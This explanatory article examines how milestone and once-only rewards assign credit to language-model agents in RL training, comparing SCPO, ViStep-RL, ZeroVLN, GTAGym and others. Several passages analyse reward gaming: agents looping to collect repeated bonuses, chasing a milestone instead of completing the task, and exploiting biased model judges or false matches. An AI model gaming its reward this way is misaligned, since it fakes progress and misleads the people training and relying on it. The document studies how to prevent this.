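A language-model agent receives a description or image of its surroundings and writes its next action as text, such as "go to fridge 1". Developers often train these agents by having them attempt the same task several times from the same starting point. The training program then calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

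Suppose an agent tries eight times to put a clean mug on a shelf, and gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every action in the successful attempts gets an advantage of 1.73, and every action in the failed ones gets −0.58. In one of the failed attempts, the agent may have found the mug, washed it and then put it on the wrong shelf. Washing the mug was right, but it gets the same −0.58 as the mistake that followed.

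These errors partly cancel over many groups, because useful actions occur more often in successful attempts. But this takes many attempts, and the agent still learns nothing from a group with no successful ones.

Once-only rewards can give failed attempts partial credit. If the program only adds these rewards to each attempt's total, the totals rank the failed attempts, but washing the mug still gets the same advantage as the mistake in the same attempt. To favour washing the mug, the program has to give the credit to that step.

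### Borrowing milestones from a successful attempt

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, do this without naming any milestones in advance. Their method, SCPO, treats the steps of a successful attempt as milestones for the failed attempts in the same group:

1. Take the longest successful attempt in the group as the reference.
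2. Describe each step of every attempt in a short text that contains the action and what happened.
3. Score how similar each failed attempt's steps are to each reference step, from 0 to 1, using a language model trained to compare texts.
4. Give a step credit if it scores at least 0.6 against a reference step that lies beyond all those already credited in that attempt.

The credit is (similarity − 0.4)/0.6, so a similarity of 0.6 gives 0.33 and a perfect match gives 1. In household tasks, the program halves this credit and adds it to the return of that one step. A failed attempt can get credit for each reference step only once, so with a 20-step reference it can receive at most 10, even if the agent keeps opening the same drawer.

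SCPO builds on an earlier method, GiGPO, which combines an advantage for the whole attempt with another that compares actions taken from the same state. The added credit affects only the comparison of actions, so the attempt's own advantage still depends on whether it succeeded.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores with up to 50 steps per attempt. A 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 93.7% of test episodes, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded in 74.8%, compared with 65.0% for GiGPO. The gains were smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues copied GiGPO's settings but took its scores from the GiGPO paper instead of rerunning it, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two sets of runs.

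### Does the once-only rule matter?

To test the rule, they trained the small model again with a version that could credit the same reference steps repeatedly. They also tested the original rule with each attempt's steps processed in chronological order, which the default version doesn't do. The table gives success rates in percent, with the mean and standard deviation over three training runs:

| ALFWorld task type | Default | Repeated credit allowed | Chronological order |
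|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 96.0 ± 4.4 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 97.0 ± 3.0 |
| Look | 88.6 ± 12.7 | 66.5 ± 10.4 | 82.8 ± 0.9 |
| Clean | 93.4 ± 8.2 | 95.7 ± 2.1 | 89.0 ± 3.9 |
| Heat | 96.5 ± 3.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 95.8 ± 7.2 |
| Cool | 92.8 ± 12.5 | 85.7 ± 9.3 | 86.0 ± 14.0 |
| Pick2 (two objects) | 90.9 ± 3.4 | 77.8 ± 12.3 | 85.2 ± 7.8 |
| All | 93.7 ± 4.1 | 90.1 ± 1.6 | 90.4 ± 2.0 |

Allowing repeated credit lowered overall success by 3.6 points. With only three runs per version, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so chance could easily explain it.

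The 22-point drop on Look tasks is more striking, at a little over two standard errors, but it is the largest of six differences, and one of six is likely to look large by luck. The 128 test episodes cover all six task types, with about 21 each on average, so one episode can change a type's score by about 5 points. Xu and colleagues argue that repeated credit makes repetition look like progress, which might hurt most in tasks with many steps. The drop on Pick2 would fit that explanation, but Heat rose to 100%, even though heating an object and putting it somewhere also takes several steps.

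The default version credits each reference step only once and only in forward order, and the test also removed both rules at the same time. A version that credited each reference step once, in any order, would show which rule matters. A count of repeated actions would show whether the agents had started to loop, but the results include only success rates.

Even with repeated credit, the agents scored above the 86.7% reported for GiGPO, so about half of the gain doesn't depend on the once-only rule. By contrast, every run with unlimited bonuses in Metoyer's grid world ended in a reversal loop. One likely reason for the difference is that repetition can't improve an attempt's own advantage for the language-model agents, since that depends only on success. The credit also goes only to failed attempts, so an agent that succeeds more often has fewer chances to collect it.

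### Routine steps can use up the credit

When each milestone is rewarded only once, it matters which of the agent's steps is matched to it. Suppose the reference attempt goes to the desk, takes the mug, goes to the sink, washes the mug, goes to the shelf and puts the mug there. A failed attempt starts by going to the shelf to look for the mug. If steps are matched in chronological order, this first step matches the fifth reference step, "go to the shelf". The forward-only rule then prevents later steps from matching the first four, so the agent earns nothing for taking and washing the mug later.

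Xu and colleagues give a similar reason for avoiding chronological order. Most attempts begin with the same routine movements, which are a poor guide to whether the attempt will succeed but can receive much of the credit in chronological order. Their default order comes from the training software, which sorts steps by text length to spread the work evenly across processors. With this order, an average of 12.0 steps per failed attempt were credited, compared with 9.7 in chronological order.

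This supports the idea that chronological order leaves useful steps without credit, although the 3.3-point difference in success is again within the range of chance. (The printed pseudocode is stricter than the written rule. It never skips a reference step, so the jump to the fifth step couldn't happen, but a routine step that resembles the next reference step could still claim its credit.)

When the program sorts by length, it can match a step near the end of an attempt to an early milestone before it has checked the beginning, so "forward" no longer means forward in time. An agent can then get full credit for doing the right things in the wrong order. Since the program assigns credit after the attempt is over, it could instead search for the chronological matching with the highest total credit. In the mug example, that would leave the first visit to the shelf unmatched and credit the later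 steps.

The choice of reference matters for a similar reason. The longest successful attempt provides the most milestones, but it probably also has the most detours, which become milestones too. Using the shortest successful attempt gave 91.7 ± 2.7%, so it's unclear from this test which is better.

### Credit for retrieving a note, even if the note is later lost

The visual agents in *ViStep-RL* keep some credit permanently and lose the rest when they undo their work. They work through a series of images but see only the current one, so they have to store notes and retrieve them later. Each task is a network of subgoals, some of which depend on others. A subgoal counts as verified only if its own evidence is valid and every subgoal it depends on is verified.

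The potential used for training is

Φ = (1/W) × Σ wᵢ × max(zᵢ, cᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of subgoal i, normally 1, and W is the sum of the weights. The value zᵢ is 1 if the subgoal is currently verified and 0 otherwise. For a subgoal that involves retrieving notes, cᵢ is the share of the required notes that the agent has retrieved at any point so far. For all others, it is zero. So zᵢ can fall, but cᵢ can't. The reward for each action is the change in Φ, minus 1 divided by the number of subgoals if the action was an error.

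Suppose a task has four subgoals: read a word in an image, store it, retrieve it and give the answer. After the first three, Φ is 0.75. If the agent then overwrites the stored note with a wrong one, storing and retrieving are no longer verified, but the agent keeps the credit for retrieving, so Φ falls only to 0.5. Correcting the note raises Φ back to 0.75. The agent has lost 0.25 and regained it, so the loop earns nothing, and the agent still loses 0.25 for any error along the way.

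*ViStep-RL* also proves that if a reward depends only on the potential before and after a step, and totals zero around every loop, it must be the change in some function of the potential. Let F(a, b) be the reward for moving from potential a to potential b, and let h(x) = F(0, x). The loop from 0 to x and back must total zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop from 0 to a to b and back to 0 must also total zero, so F(a, b) = h(b) − h(a).

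A high-water-mark reward falls outside this result, because it also depends on the record.

In the main reward test, a 3-billion-parameter model that received the change in potential as reward completed 25.8% of 500 tasks with all evidence in order. A version that received the whole potential again at every step completed 22.6%, a difference of 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6). A version with no progress reward completed 23.8%. Rewarding the same progress repeatedly therefore seems to have been no better than not rewarding it, and possibly worse.

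That test supports rewarding progress only once, but it doesn't show whether an agent should lose the credit when it loses the progress. The closest evidence comes from removing the special credit for retrieved notes. Completed tasks fell from 129 to 122 out of 500, and from 31 to 26 out of 200 on a separate set. These differences are small, and the change not only made the credit temporary but also removed the immediate reward for a useful search whose other requirements weren't yet in place.

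### Four other ways to reward partial success

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to operate phone apps. A language model reads a successful attempt and writes an ordered list of milestones, such as opening the search box. When the agent finds a better route, the language model revises the list, so it can drop milestones that were detours. The program compares each action only with the next milestone, and each milestone can earn a reward only once.

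Failed attempts also get a reward that isn't once-only. If an attempt reaches three of four milestones, every step in it receives 0.75, whether or not that step helped. This doesn't obviously favour longer failures, because the program compares the rewards of single steps rather than adding them up. Removing this shared reward hurt performance more than any other change tested, so once-only rewards alone weren't enough for failed attempts in this system. The shared reward may help by separating attempts that nearly succeeded from those that achieved little.

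A 7-billion-parameter agent trained with the full method completed 44.0% of the phone tasks in AndroidWorld, compared with 39.7% when it learned from success alone.

*ZeroVLN* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses just one milestone. Its agent follows written directions through simulated buildings and receives a one-time reward when it first enters the goal region. It also receives a reward for completing the task, which on two of the three benchmarks means stopping in that region. A signed reward for distance and a capped reward for seeing new relevant objects guide it along the way. An agent that enters the goal region and then leaves loses its distance reward but keeps the reward for arriving.

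Without the reward for completing the task, the agent still visited the goal region often but completed fewer tasks. Visits fell sharply when the reward for arriving there was removed instead. The agent evidently learned different things from the two rewards. Even when trained with both, it entered the goal region in 66.7% of episodes on the R2R benchmark but stopped there in only 52.7%.

Huang and colleagues also compared two ways to assign credit. Judging each round of decisions separately led to more visits to the goal region, but success declined during training. Giving every round the same advantage, based on the whole attempt, led to fewer visits but more completed tasks. They attribute the difference to separate judgement, which can reinforce the decision that reached the goal region even if the agent then fails. Attaching a milestone's reward to a particular step therefore helps to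 single out useful actions, but can also teach the agent to pursue the milestone at the expense of completing the task.

*From History to State* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds penalties for going backwards. A program tracks which subgoals the agent has completed and lists them in the agent's prompt, so the agent can see the history its reward depends on. In the science tasks, the agent can earn each milestone bonus only once. In ALFWorld, the agent earns 1.0 for advancing to the next subgoal and 3.0 for success, and loses 0.3 for falling back late in the task.

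It is unclear from the reward table whether the agent can earn the 1.0 again after falling back. If it can, the penalty is too small. Leaving the destination and returning would deduct 0.3, and likely penalties for wandering, revisiting two places and taking two steps would raise the deduction to 0.67, so the agent would still gain at least 0.33 per round. If the 1.0 can be earned only once, the agent loses up to 0.67 in the same round. The penalties in WebShop are better matched to the rewards. Choosing a required option earns 0.15, while choosing a wrong one deducts 0.10 and going back to a previous action deducts another 0.10. An agent that switched away and back would lose 0.07 after step penalties, even if it could earn the 0.15 repeatedly.

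The trained agents showed no obvious sign of looping. They succeeded in 89.6% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, in about 16 steps on average. On WebShop, they succeeded in 76.8% of tasks when trained with the full reward and 72.2% when trained with only the final task reward.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *GTAGym*, avoid both milestones and records. They train an agent on walking tasks in a simulated city, which they also use to recreate missions from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A successful attempt earns 1. A failed attempt earns

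0.3 × max(0, 1 − d_T/d₀),

where d₀ is the walking distance to the goal at the start and d_T is the distance at the end. Either kind of attempt loses 0.1 if it takes more than 100 rounds.

The reward depends only on the final distance, so an agent earns nothing for going in a loop or approaching the goal only briefly. An agent that starts 100 metres away, comes within 5 metres and then returns to the start receives nothing. If the formula used the closest distance instead, the agent would receive 0.285. However, a nearly successful attempt looks like a useless one if the agent loses its way near the end. The reward also applies to the whole attempt, so it doesn't show which steps brought the agent closer.

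With this reward, success rose from 54.2% to 72.9% on new walking tasks and from 15% to 23% on 100 tasks in the original game. Chen and colleagues trained with only this reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rewarding distance.

### Who decides that a milestone was reached?

All these rewards depend on recognising progress correctly. A program that reads a simulator's state can do this most reliably, but even a simple event needs careful rules. To count an arrival on foot, Chen and colleagues require the character to be within about 3 metres of the goal and on the ground, not in mid-jump. Passing underneath a rooftop goal doesn't count, and neither does the agent's claim that it has finished. For tasks in the original game, people checked the results on video.

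A weak check can accept an action that achieved nothing. In one test in *ViStep-RL*, the researchers corrupted the agent's stored notes. About 60% of the agent's tool calls still succeeded, but it completed no task with valid evidence. A milestone for "the search tool returned a result" would still have earned the agent a reward. The actual check covers the text in the note, the image it came from and the tool call that produced it.

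Writing such checks takes work, and agents can perform worse when a language model does it. Xie and colleagues had one write the tracking program and reward rules for WebShop. After training on examples, agents with the generated version did almost as well as those with the handmade one (61.2% against 62.2%). After reinforcement learning, they trailed by 11 points (65.8% against 76.8%). Because the gap grew once the rewards were in use, the generated reward rules are the likelier cause, although the two versions also gave the agents different information about their progress.

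Text similarity can be computed without access to the simulator, but it measures how alike two descriptions are, not whether the action helped. Xu and colleagues found that 74% of the credited steps in a sample matched a step in a successful attempt word for word. Even a step that matches exactly can be useless in context, such as going to the sink before finding the mug. Their method brought no clear improvement in mathematics or programming. They attribute this to the comparison model, which can't reliably distinguish a correct step from a subtly wrong one.

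A model can also judge the agent's progress directly. Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores can be biased and that agents may learn to exploit them. They compared their milestones with process rewards, which score every step and usually come from a model. For the larger agent, process rewards did worse than a success-only reward on AndroidWorld (36.2% against 39.7%) but better on a set of simpler interface tasks (58.8% against 51.1%). The milestones did best on both. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a model as the judge, because the two methods also differ in how often they give rewards.

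A once-only rule limits the harm from a judge's errors but doesn't make the judge more accurate. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, a false match with a similarity of 0.7 gives a credit of 0.5, which is halved to 0.25 in household tasks. Repeating that match 30 times in a household task would earn 7.5 without the rule, but only 0.25 with it. The agent still has many chances to trigger a false match. If each useless step has a 2% chance of matching the next milestone, the chance of at least one false match in 50 steps is 64%.

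A false match also uses up the milestone, so the agent gets nothing when it actually reaches that milestone. With a signed reward, this error can be reversed, because the agent loses the credit once the program detects the mistake.

Stricter matching makes the program miss milestones instead, which is especially harmful when the list is ordered. If the program fails to recognise the second milestone, it can't credit the third or any later one. Suppose an attempt reaches five milestones, and the program has one chance to recognise each, with a 90% probability of success. It would credit 4.5 on average if it checked them independently, but only 3.7 if it had to credit each one before checking for the next.

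Group training can also undo part of the cap. Suppose eight actions from failed attempts start in the same state, and one of them receives a false credit of 0.25 while the others receive nothing. After the program subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, that action has an advantage of 2.65. Halving the credit would leave the advantage at 2.65, because the standard deviation would halve too. If the two advantages in the mug example counted equally, the 2.65 would outweigh the −0.58 for the failed attempt, and training would make the useless action more likely. Huang and colleagues subtract the average of the other attempts but don't divide by the standard deviation, so a smaller credit has a smaller effect.
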